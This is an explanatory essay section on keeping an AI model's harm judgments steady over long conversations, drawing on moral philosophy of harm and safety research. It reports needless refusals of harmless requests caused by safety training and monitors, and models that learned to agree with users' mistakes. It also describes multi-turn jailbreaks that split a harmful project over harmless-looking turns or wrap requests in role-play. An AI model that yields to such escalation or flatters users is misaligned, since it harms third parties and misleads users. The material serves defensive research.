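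The restatement test assumes that we can agree on which facts are relevant, but people's moral judgments also respond to context in disputed ways. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared these responses with those of 22 language models. They used 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Sauter and Schirmer then added one of three kinds of context where it fitted the dilemma:

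- *Consequences*: the text spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life.
- *Emotion*: the text describes the suffering vividly, for example by mentioning terrified screams.
- *Relationship*: the people in danger are close to the person deciding, such as family members.

Each model answered every version 60 times, always in a fresh conversation, with varied wording and answer order. The *contextual preference shift* is the change in the probability of choosing to break the rule. If a model chose to kill the gang leader in 12 of 60 answers to the original dilemma and 18 of 60 when the hostages were family, the shift would be 0.30 − 0.20, or 10 percentage points.

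Nearly all the models became more willing to break rules when given more context, usually by 5 to 15 points. Models that strongly favoured following the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the less decided ones, so a stricter model's judgments are not necessarily more stable.

On average, spelling out the consequences moved the models most, followed by emotion and then relationship. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found the opposite order, with shifts of 12.2 points for relationship, 10.5 for emotion and 8.3 for consequences. The contrast is only suggestive, because the differences between the three human figures are small and the models' ranking comes from a much larger set of dilemmas.

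A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't always respond to context as they did. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the human majority on 45 percent of the dilemmas. The shifts in its judgments had a correlation of 0.43 with the shifts in people's when relationships changed, but −0.12 when the text became more emotional. OpenHermes 2.5, a smaller model, agreed with the majority on only 35 percent, but its correlation for emotion was 0.61. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation of 0.4 could easily arise by chance, so these figures are too uncertain to rank the models.

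Matching the shifts in human judgments may not be the right goal. Sauter and Schirmer designed the variations to leave the physical consequences unchanged. In the hostage case, the original text already says that killing the leader would save lives, so a phrase about preventing greater loss of life adds more emphasis than information. By the restatement test, much of the resulting shift looks like drift, even if people's judgments shift too. The emotional version is less clear, because readers may learn from the screams how badly the hostages are suffering.

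Replacing strangers with family changes a fact, but people disagree about whether that fact matters morally. Many think we owe more to our families than to strangers, while others would call it favouritism to break a rule only for a relative. The restatement test can't settle this disagreement, because it can only show whether a model treats the relationship differently when it is revealed gradually rather than all at once.

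Sauter and Schirmer found that they could make models more or less sensitive to context by steering their activations. They suggest that a legal assistant might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. But reducing sensitivity overall would not by itself make a model judge harm by a fixed standard, because the model might respond less to relevant facts as well as to emphasis and tone.

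### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In the October 2025 Model Spec, how much influence context has depends on the rule. Contextual cues can override *guidelines*, the lowest level of rule. For instance, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override the guideline against swearing. Other defaults change only if a user or developer explicitly asks. Nothing in a conversation can override *root* rules, the highest level.

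One root rule forbids detailed, actionable steps for illicit or dangerous activities. The Spec's example is a precise recipe for methamphetamine, which the model must withhold even if the user has a historical or educational purpose. It may still explain in general terms what the drug is and why it is dangerous. Because the rule limits the detail of the answer rather than the topic, context can still affect what the model discusses. When a request is ambiguous and has a reasonable harmless interpretation, the model should assume good intentions.

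The Spec also comes close to requiring an anchored judgment. It says that lower-level content should not influence how the model interprets higher-level principles. This content includes the model's own previous messages, users' moral and logical arguments, and attempts to make the model adopt another persona. The rule protects the standard from a persuasive user, but it also means the model should generally refuse to engage with a user's argument that it is misapplying a rule, even when the user is correct.

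OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The new version groups its guidance under five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, and is meant to support good judgment in situations that a model's instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

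A new subsection, "Consider context carefully", explains how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence about what people want. KIberblick quotes the subsection's warning that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred, and should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. When a situation is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

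These rules are mostly about understanding what a user wants, but they also suit judgments about harm. A model that infers a harmless purpose from a friendly conversation should treat that purpose as an inference and ask before relying on it for something risky.

The reorganisation seems to have left the fixed limits in place. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the "red line" principles unchanged and the hierarchy of authority fundamentally the same. He criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases. This matters because conversation history most often changes verdicts on borderline requests.

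Harm spread over several turns needs more interpretation. The 2025 version treats forbidden content that has been disguised, for example in a cipher or another language, as equivalent to the content itself. By the same reasoning, a forbidden recipe delivered one step at a time is still forbidden. The 2026 version adds that models should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. But these rules work best when the assembled answer would plainly be forbidden. The questions about the evening class and the quiet streets contain no forbidden content, so the model would have to recognise the danger from the foreseeable consequences of its answers taken together.

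Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's published standard for its models, the constitution for Claude, as focused on character and virtue. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast may have widened with the 2026 update. OpenAI defends its approach in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, arguing that if its models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people.

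The two approaches might resist drift in different ways. A written rule gives a model the same words to return to at every turn, but a user can look for harmful requests that the words don't cover. Good character could help a model recognise the danger in the questions about the evening class without a rule about them. However, its judgment would then depend more on how it understands the situation, and a long conversation can change that understanding. The approaches can be combined by training a model to exercise judgment within limits that no conversation can change.

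## Which baseline should define harm?

A model could pass the restatement test and still measure harm from the wrong starting point. If it counts only the harm its next answer would add, it will give the restated request the same low harm rating as the original, even if the earlier answers have made the situation dangerous.

Language models aren't alone in needing a baseline. Many philosophers think that harm itself is comparative, so that to harm people is to leave them worse off than in some other situation. They disagree about which situation. Let w be how well off a person is after an event. The main accounts are:

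- *Temporal*: the event harms the person if w < w_before, meaning that they are worse off than they were before it.
- *Counterfactual*: the event harms the person if w < w_without, meaning that they are worse off than they would have been without it.
- *Non-comparative*: the event harms the person if it puts them in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain or injury, whatever the alternative was.

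All three face serious objections. The philosopher Ben Bradley called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions, as Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) recount in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*.

### Worse than before

The temporal account is the easiest to apply, because it compares two things that actually happened. If a punch breaks someone's nose, they are worse off than they were a minute earlier, so the punch harmed them.

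Comparing a person's condition before and after an action can give the wrong answer about harm when that condition was already changing. Suppose a patient is recovering until a nurse gives them the wrong drug, which stops the recovery. The patient is no worse off than before, but the nurse has harmed them. Or suppose a doctor slows a fatal disease. After a month of treatment the patient is worse off than at the start, but the doctor has helped.

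Most philosophers regard such counterexamples as fatal. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2022) defends the temporal account against them and combines it with the non-comparative account. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends another version, which requires the event to have *caused* the decline. Under this requirement, the disease harms the declining patient and the doctor does not.

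In a conversation, "before" could mean before the latest answer or before the first one. The temporal account doesn't settle which.

### Worse than would otherwise have happened

On the counterfactual account, as stated in Hanna's *Harm* (2015), an event is harmful overall for someone if they are better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. This gives the right result for both patients. According to a paper by Adam Wingårdh, announced in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), counterfactual accounts are dominant. Wingårdh criticises them too, but thinks objections based on special cases have limited force.

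Bradley considered two of those objections very serious. One is *preemption*, in which something else would have caused the same damage. Suppose Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off than he would have been without it. Yet it seems obvious that the heart attack harmed him.

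Feinberg (1986), in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, discusses a real case from 1932. A boy falling to certain death touched an electric wire that a power company had negligently left live, and died at once. Feinberg thinks the company did harm him, but that the harm was much less grave because he had only about a second left to live. This reasoning works only if the other cause would have killed the victim later, since a victim who would have died at the same moment anyway loses no time.

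The other objection is that the account wrongly counts failing to benefit people as harming them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him.

Feinberg suggests asking what would have happened if the person had acted *as they should have*, rather than if they hadn't acted. By this test, Batman did no harm, because he had no duty to give away his clubs. But a model can't use the test to work out what it should do, because the test already depends on the answer. Someone would first have to specify the model's duties.

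A third difficulty, the *non-identity problem*, arises when an action affects who comes to exist. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, imagines a lax policy on radioactive waste that will cause burns, deformities and early deaths. By changing people's daily lives, the policy also changes who has children with whom and when. The people who suffer would never have existed under a stricter policy, so the lax policy has not made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. McMahan (1997), in *Wrongful Life*, credits Derek Parfit with naming the problem and describes a version with a negligent doctor. If the doctor had screened properly, the parents would have had a different child.

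Feinberg reports that the philosopher Wayne Sumner suggested comparing the actual child with the child who would have been born instead. Feinberg found this attractive but thought it departed sharply from what people normally mean by harm.

### Bad states, whatever the alternative

Harman addresses the non-identity problem by dropping the requirement that harm leave someone worse off than they would have been. On this view, causing someone pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity harms them, even if they wouldn't otherwise have existed.

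An obvious objection is that surgeons would then harm their patients. Harman accepts that they do, but whether an action harms someone is a separate question from whether it is wrong. Removing an appendix damages the patient's body, which is a reason against operating, but the patient would otherwise suffer more and die, which is a stronger reason in favour.

Harman also considers the reply that "bad" must mean "worse than something". If so, the comparison could be with life in a healthy bodily state, which doesn't depend on what else might have happened. The people at risk in a conversation usually exist whatever the model says, but a fixed baseline is still useful for judging harm because the conversation history can't change how bad a burn is compared with healthy skin.

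The view is harder to apply to other kinds of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, point out that someone who steals half of a lottery prize harms the winner, although having half the prize isn't a bad state. Harman offers clear cases of harm and not a complete definition, so this example doesn't refute her. But a model also has to judge fraud and theft, so it would need a longer list of bad states or another account for those harms.

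Seana Shiffrin's non-comparative account is broader. As Rabenberg explains in *Harm*, Shiffrin thinks a harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it creates a serious clash or gulf between it and their will. This could cover losses that leave the body intact, but to apply it, a model would have to know a good deal about what the victim wants.

### A default action

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual account into a formula. The formula compares what happened with what would have happened under a chosen *default action*, which need not be doing nothing. If we leave out the background circumstances and assume that only the outcome matters to the person, the harm of action a with outcome y is

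h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here ā is the default action, Y_ā is the outcome it would have produced, and U is the value of an outcome to the person. The sum covers every outcome y\* that the default action might have produced. Each term is the amount by which the person would have been better off, or zero if they wouldn't have been, multiplied by the probability of that outcome given what actually happened.

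Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 percent, so half of those, or 20 percent of all patients, die. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. The death rates are equal, but Richens and colleagues report that doctors prefer treatment 1. If the default is no treatment, the formula explains why. Treatment 1 has a harm of zero, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an average harm of 0.1, because half of the 20 percent it kills would have survived without it.

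The formula does not determine whether a harm is worth causing. To decide that, Richens and colleagues subtract λh from the value of an outcome, where λ measures how strongly the person choosing wants to avoid causing harm.

In the golf clubs case, whether Batman harms Robin depends on the default. If Batman's default is to keep his clubs, keeping them does no harm. If Batman were a shop assistant and Robin had already paid, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm Robin.

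### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility* d, a level of well-being that the person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse than the default (u < d).
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one (u < u′).

The second condition relies on a definition of causation that lets us hold some facts fixed while we imagine the alternative. In Batman's case, we imagine that he had no heart attack but hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. He survives in this alternative, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

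To measure the amount of harm, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

and take the highest value over the alternatives. This is the gap between the actual outcome and either the default or the alternative, whichever is lower. In their example, Alice's restaurant bill is $100, and each dollar of tip is worth 0.01 to the waiter. The customary tip is 20 percent, so d = 0.2. If Alice has only $5 and tips $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because she couldn't have given more than $5. If she had $30, the same tip would do a harm of 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19.

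The two groups disagree about the treatments. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with all the alternatives and take a cure as the default outcome. Treatment 2 then harms the 20 percent of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16 percent, because 20 percent die after it and treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is giving no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody.

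Richens and colleagues reply that measuring harm against a default level can classify a harmless act as harmful. Suppose Alice keeps her golf clubs and Eve robs Bob, but Eve would have left Bob alone if he had been holding a club. For Eve to have harmed Bob under this definition, the default must be higher than his position after the robbery. But Alice could have prevented the robbery by giving Bob the clubs, so the definition implies that she harmed him too.

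### Eight answers that each add one unit

Suppose a user asks eight questions, and each answer adds one unit of expected harm to other people. The developer allows each conversation to add at most three units. The table shows how the rating depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Answer 1 | Answer 4 | Answer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous turn (temporal) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusing this one question (counterfactual) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
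| The start of the conversation (temporal) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Giving no help at any point (counterfactual) | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Each answer adds 1 unit relative to the previous turn, so a judge that checks each answer separately against the limit of 3 never refuses. The whole conversation adds 8 units relative to giving no help, and a judge that checks the running total refuses at the fourth question. The temporal and counterfactual accounts can each produce either result, depending on whether they compare one answer or the whole conversation.

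The ratings of 1 are accurate, and they add up to the total. If r_t is the risk after answer t, then

(r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + … + (r₈ − r₇) = r₈ − r₀ = 8

A judge could rate each answer separately if it kept a running total of its ratings and compared that with the limit. Unlike a running baseline, the total shows how far the conversation has moved from where it started.

For medical treatment given in stages, Richens and colleagues sketch a version of their formula that can fail to account for the total harm. At each stage, it compares the treatment's result with what the standard treatment would have achieved from the patient's *current* state. Applied to this conversation with refusal as the default, the formula gives a penalty of one unit at every turn. If an answer's benefit outweighs that penalty at the first question, an equal benefit will outweigh it at the eighth. A planner that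 looked ahead could count all eight penalties before starting, but a model usually doesn't know what the user will ask next.

If the baseline is instead a default level d, set at 3 units of risk, the first three answers do no harm, because the situation is still no worse than the default. The fourth is harmful because it raises the risk to 4, when refusing would have kept it at 3. Each later answer that adds risk is harmful for the same reason. Each harmful answer still does only 1 unit of harm, since min(d, u′) is the utility at the previous turn, but the yes/no verdict changes at the right place. If the user then asks for a cake recipe, answering is harmless, because the recipe doesn't increase the risk.

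The non-comparative account can give a similar verdict if we can specify the bad state, such as someone having a working method for poisoning a neighbour. Both accounts can base a verdict on a single answer, but the judge still needs the contents of the earlier answers to predict what state the next one will produce.

### Harm by small contributions

In real conversations, answers rarely add equal amounts of risk. A harmful project may need every piece of information, or any one of several answers may be enough. The table shows the counterfactual harm of each answer, which is how much the risk would fall if we removed only that answer from a finished conversation that adds 8 units of risk.

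| How the answers combine | Each answer | Sum over eight answers | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds one unit | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| The project needs all eight | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| Any one is enough | 0 | 0 | 8 |

If the project needs all eight answers, refusing any one would have prevented the entire harm, so the separate ratings add up to far too much. If any one answer is enough, refusing just one would have changed nothing, so the ratings add up to zero. Only the comparison with no help at all gives a total of 8 in every case.

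Tomlin (2022) illustrates the last row with the killing of Julius Caesar. Many people stab him, and one stab is enough to kill. If Brutus had held back, Caesar would still have died, and the same is true of each of the others. If harming someone means making them worse off than if you hadn't acted, nobody harmed Caesar. Tomlin focuses on the reverse case, where each act makes someone worse off but the acts together don't.

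Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by using a definition of causation under which the whole set of stabs is the cause of death and each stab is part of that cause. Parfit made a moral argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of a thousand victims. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone makes no noticeable difference. Gardner, in *A Deontological Approach to Future Consequences*, calls the difficulty the "inconsequentiality problem" and argues that we have harm-based reasons both collectively and individually.

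The torturers are different people, who may not be able to coordinate. In a conversation, one model gives all eight answers, so treating them as a single course of action is much easier to justify. This is harder when a user spreads the questions over several conversations or models, because then no judge sees the whole set.

### Information that was available anyway

Suppose the user would have found the answer with a quick search if the model had refused. The temporal account measures an increase of one unit, because the user now knows something they didn't before, while the counterfactual account measures zero. Kamm (2003) raises the same question about legal liability for an injury the victim would have suffered anyway, which is whether to compare the victim with their uninjured state or with how they would have ended up.

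Each formal definition can treat this as a case of preemption. The definition from Beckers and colleagues lets us hold fixed that the user didn't search, so the model's answer does one unit of harm if the default is no added risk. Richens and colleagues distinguish *total* harm from *direct* harm. Total harm is zero because it includes the effect of a refusal on what the user does next. Direct harm is one because it ignores that effect. They think both are legitimate answers to different questions, and that the person asking has to say which they mean.

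When a model decides whether to answer, total harm seems more relevant because it measures what a refusal would prevent. Direct harm is more relevant to judging afterwards who is responsible. Thieme reaches a related conclusion about preemption in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, arguing that a situation raises a particular question and only some alternatives are relevant to it.

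But judging each answer separately can understate the harm when a project needs several pieces of information, even if each piece is easy to find online. Suppose the user needs eight answers and would have found each one independently with a probability of 90 percent. The model raises the chance of having any particular answer by only 10 percentage points. Without the model, though, the chance of finding all eight would have been 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent, so the whole conversation raises the chance of having them all by about 57 points.

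The excuse also becomes circular if several companies use it. If every model would give the same answer, each company can say its own refusal would change nothing, just as each of Caesar's killers could have said that Caesar would have died without his help.

### Who chooses the default

Neither formal definition specifies a default. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever applies the formula. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing one and think reasonable people can disagree. Failing to tip a waiter does harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Similarly, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by ending their life may be assuming different defaults.

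A default can also change over time. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a medicine keeps a patient stable without curing them. If the default is full health, the medicine can count as harmful because surgery might have cured the patient. Once the patient is used to the medicine, their stable condition becomes a reasonable default, and the medicine counts as harmless. Beckers and colleagues also cite experiments in which people chose differently in low-value and high-value settings, even though they knew the setting didn't affect their chances. One possible explanation is that people's defaults fall when they expect less.

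That may be sensible for a patient who has adjusted to an illness, but in a conversation it would recreate the running baseline. If the accepted level of risk rose by one unit with every answer, none of the eight answers would leave the situation worse than the default, so all of them would count as harmless. Letting the user choose the default wouldn't work either, because the harm may fall on someone else.

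The developer therefore has to set the default before the conversation starts. OpenAI partly does this with rules that no conversation can override. Facts can still determine which default applies, since a locksmith's customer and a burglar's victim can reasonably expect different things from someone who knows about locks.

Always using refusal as the baseline is simple, but it means that a refusal can never count as harm. Suppose someone writes that a friend has taken an overdose and asks what to do. Measured against refusal, a model that declines to answer has only failed to benefit them. A developer who thinks that anyone in an emergency should at least get basic safety information can make that the baseline instead, and the refusal then counts as harm.

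## Can a model be trained to keep its standard of harm steady?

Once a developer has chosen a default, the model has to apply it the same way on the fortieth turn as on the first. Training a model to make anchored judgments means teaching it to keep its rating of a request the same when conversation histories differ only in irrelevant ways, and to change the rating when they differ in a relevant fact.

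### A loss with two terms

Training adjusts a model to lower a number called the *loss*, so each requirement needs its own term. Let J(h, x) be the model's harm rating of request x after history h. The histories h and h′ differ only in irrelevant ways, while h⁺ adds a fact to h that should raise the rating by D. Then

loss = average of [J(h, x) − J(h′, x)]² + λ · average of [J(h⁺, x) − J(h, x) − D]²

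where λ is the weight of the second term.

Training on the first term alone could teach a model to ignore harm that builds up. In the project where each of eight answers adds one unit of harm, suppose the user asks for one of those answers after three different histories: small talk, the same small talk in a friendlier tone, and the other seven answers. If harm is measured from the start of the conversation, the correct ratings are 1, 1 and 8, so D is 7. The table compares two imaginary judges.

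| Judge | Small talk | Friendlier small talk | Seven earlier answers | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the history | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 49 |
| Reads the history, but tone sways it slightly | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.25 | 0 |

The judge that ignores the history does better on the first term. A model that reads the history will probably pick up some of its tone along with the facts, and ignoring all of it is an easy way to avoid that. Only the second term penalises a model for missing the seven earlier answers.

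Someone has to supply D, and the restatement test offers a way to do it. Let r be the restated request, and let J₀ be the rating from a frozen copy of the model. Training could then minimise [J(h, x) − J₀(r)]². If the frozen copy rates the restatements correctly, it gives 1 to the restatement of the request after small talk and 8 to the one after the seven answers, so a model that ignored the history couldn't match both. This one term would meet both requirements, but the trained model would also learn the frozen copy's mistakes.

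### Training on pairs of prompts

The closest existing method is *consistency training*, which teaches a model to behave the same way on two versions of a prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired a clean prompt, such as a plain harmful request, with a wrapped version, which surrounds the request with role-play or other text that tends to make models comply. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean version and answered the wrapped one.

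They compared two methods. *Bias-augmented consistency training*, or BCT, holds the output fixed. The model answers the clean prompt, and training then raises the probability of that same answer after the wrapped prompt. *Activation consistency training*, or ACT, holds the activations fixed:

ACT loss = average of ‖a(wrapped) − a₀(clean)‖²

Here, a is the list of activations in the model being trained and a₀ is the list in a frozen copy. The average covers every layer and the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Training on all tokens made the model's behaviour unstable.

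The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two tests of each kind.

| Training | Wrapped harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On one of the sets of harmful requests, BCT cut the share that the model answered from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. It also made the model refuse considerably more harmless requests, whereas ACT caused almost no increase. These harmless requests looked harmful, so the increase in refusals would be smaller in ordinary use. Irpan and colleagues also left out the usual training examples that discourage needless refusals, to compare the methods on their own.

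These tests measured only whether the model refused, so they don't show whether its judgment of harm became steadier. For BCT, there is some reason to doubt that it did. Irpan and colleagues used BCT to train a smaller model to stop agreeing with users' mistakes. The training made the model's answers to the two versions of a prompt more alike, but moved its activations on them further apart. The model evidently learned to give the same answer without processing the two prompts in the same way.

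ACT is more likely to steady the judgment of harm. If w is a harm direction of length one, the harm scores a · w and a₀ · w differ by at most ‖a − a₀‖, so an ACT loss of zero would make the two scores equal at every shared token, for every such direction. In practice the loss doesn't reach zero, and the shared tokens include those just before the reply, where activations mostly reflect the decision to refuse. ACT could bring the activations closer together there by steadying that decision more than the judgment of harm.

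Both methods are also awkward to apply to conversations. The obvious clean prompt is the last message without its history, but in an escalating conversation that message may be a harmless-looking request for more detail. Training the model to answer that message as if it had no history would teach the model to ignore the build-up. Keeping only pairs in which the model refuses the clean version avoids this, but leaves out every request that is harmful only because of what came before. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information may learn to ignore too much.

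### A consistent model can have a worse standard

Consistency training copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when that behaviour is bad. They applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, to 108 models they had trained to misbehave in one of four ways.

The effect of consistency training depended on the kind of misbehaviour. ACT reduced cheating on tasks by 55.2 percentage points and BCT reduced it by 48.5. But in models that tended to confirm users' wrong answers, ACT increased that behaviour by 18.8 points and BCT by 10.0. Africa and Mani suggest that cheating takes many forms and breaks down when the prompt changes, while agreeing with the user is a stable habit that consistency reinforces. By the same reasoning, if a model already goes along with each small step on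 the clean prompts, consistency training might strengthen that habit.

The training can also unintentionally change a model's standard of harm. On a separate test of harmful requests, the models' average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. These models had been artificially damaged, and ordinary chat training seems to offer some protection. In Llama models with chat training, consistency methods left agreement with users' errors almost unchanged on average, while in the versions without chat training it rose by 19.8 points.

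### Interrupting harmful output

An older approach, the circuit breakers described earlier, targets the harmful reply itself and doesn't compare versions of a prompt at all. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained a model on two sets of text, one harmful and one harmless. Let r₀ be the original model's activations on a piece of text and r the activations of the model under training. The two losses are

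rerouting loss (harmful text) = max(0, cos(r₀, r))

retain loss (harmless text) = ‖r₀ − r‖

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two lists of activations. If the original activations on a harmful passage are (3, 4), new activations of (4, 3) give a rerouting loss of 0.96, while (4, −3) give a loss of 0. Training therefore turns the activations on harmful text away from the original ones that led the model to produce it, and keeps the activations on harmless text where they were. At first only the rerouting loss counts, and by the end the two losses have equal weight.

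Circuit breakers hardly changed the scores on general tests, but refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.2 to 6.2 percent in Llama 3 8B and from 2.0 to 3.4 percent in a Mistral model. Zou and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which did nearly as well against single-message attacks. They trained a small neural network as a probe on the same data and stopped the reply as soon as the probe flagged a token. Across five settings, the probe cut Llama's average rate of harmful compliance from 32.6 to 6.8 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for circuit breakers. Both methods had the same rate of needless refusals.

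The two terms in circuit breakers contrast harmful text with harmless text, and neither compares the same request under two conversation histories. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations. An experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues comes closest to testing whether circuit breakers keep the model's judgment of harm steady. Its harm readings tended to fall as turns were added, in the hardened model too. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) found that the original paper may have overestimated the method's resistance to attacks that directly alter the numbers representing the input.

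### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Training a model or monitor on whole conversations comes closer to the second requirement. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) introduces HarmAmp, a benchmark built from 432 harmful projects and 446 harmless ones that may sound sensitive. A harmful project qualified only if a model's help would add substantially to what a web search provides, the result would be usable, and the work naturally took at least three stages. The project plans average four steps, and another model plays the user who follows them.

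Guo and colleagues tested 132 of the harmful projects, first as a single message stating the whole goal and then as a conversation in which the simulated user worked through the plan. They repeated the conversations with a monitor called TrajSafe, described below. The table shows how often a safety classifier found a harmful reply, and how often the models refused something in the harmless conversations.

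| Model | Harmful reply: one message | Harmful reply: conversation | Harmful reply: conversation with TrajSafe | Needless refusal: without TrajSafe | Needless refusal: with TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% | 86.4% | 9.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.8% | 42.4% | 0.8% | 21.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 14.4% | 0.8% | 12.3% | 15.1% |

The first two columns compare versions of the project that don't contain the same facts. The single message includes the goal, while the simulated user may never state it. The much more permissive response when the project is split across turns therefore isn't necessarily evidence of severe drift. A fairer comparison would use a restatement of what the user had revealed by the final turn, as in the study by Zheng and colleagues.

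TrajSafe is a separate small model that reads the conversation before each reply and can pass the assistant an instruction. It might tell the assistant to ask about the user's purpose, leave out certain details, suggest a safer goal or refuse. Guo and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and learns from a score. The score for a whole conversation is

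R = 0.5 · (1 − harm) + 0.5 · s

where harm runs from 0 to 1 and s rewards intervening at the right times. In a harmless conversation, s is 1 if the monitor stays silent and at most 0.3 if it intervenes. In a harmful one, s is 0 if the monitor never intervenes, 1 if it intervenes once or twice, and 0.3 lower for each further intervention. For example, a single intervention in a harmless four-turn conversation gives s = 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.225. Even if no harm occurs, R falls from 1 to about 0.61.

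Like the two-term loss, this score penalizes both a monitor that always steps in and one that never does. The monitor reduced the rate of harmful replies in conversation to about the rate when the user states the goal outright. With the best competing safety classifier, Llama still gave harmful replies in 29.6 percent of the harmful conversations and refused needlessly in 55.5 percent of the harmless ones. TrajSafe made the wait per turn 34 percent longer with Llama and lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by at most 0.4 points. It also worked on tasks from a different benchmark, though less well, cutting Llama's rate of harmful replies from 73.1 to 15.4 percent.

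None of this makes the assistant's own judgment steadier, because Guo and colleagues left the assistant unchanged. The monitor's standard now has to stay steady, and the monitor also reads a growing conversation history. It was trained on conversations labeled for the user's overall goal, but Guo and colleagues didn't test whether its decisions stay the same when only the tone or order of a conversation changes.

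*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) trained the assistant itself, a model that handles images as well as text, on dialogues of one to ten turns. In one example, when a harmful request was split over four turns, the original model gave an unsafe answer, while the trained model kept withholding the harmful details and offered defensive alternatives. *One Turn Too Late* describes a defence that looks for the earliest turn at which the next reply would give the user enough to do harm. This amounts to measuring harm from the start of the conversation and limiting what the user could do with all the answers together.

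### A fixed safe region for the dialogue

A running total needs some memory of the conversation. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, built one outside the assistant, borrowing from the control theory that engineers use to keep robots within safe limits. A small network turns each user message into a list of numbers, u, that summarises its meaning. Another network updates a *state*, x, which stands for the conversation so far:

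x_k = f(x_(k−1), u_k)

Before the assistant sees message k, a third network predicts from the old state and the new message how a judge would label the exchange. The danger score is

s = P(unsafe) − the highest probability of any safe label

and the filter blocks the message if s + η is zero or more. Suppose the network gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.40 and the four safe labels 0.35, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. The score is 0.05, so the filter blocks the message even though it is probably safe. The same message could pass early in a conversation and fail later, because the state has changed while η has not.

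Hu and colleagues aim for *invariant safety*, meaning that once a conversation is in the safe region, no plausible next message can move it out. Their proof applies to the learned networks and assumes, among other things, that the attacks in the data are the worst possible at each turn. These assumptions can fail in real conversations, as the results for Llama 3 8B show.

| | No filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 |
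|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually escalating attacks that succeeded | 45.0% | 36.0% | 18.0% |
| General-knowledge questions answered correctly | 66.0% | 64.5% | 46.7% |
| Harmless but harmful-sounding requests refused | 7.8% | 8.7% | 9.6% |

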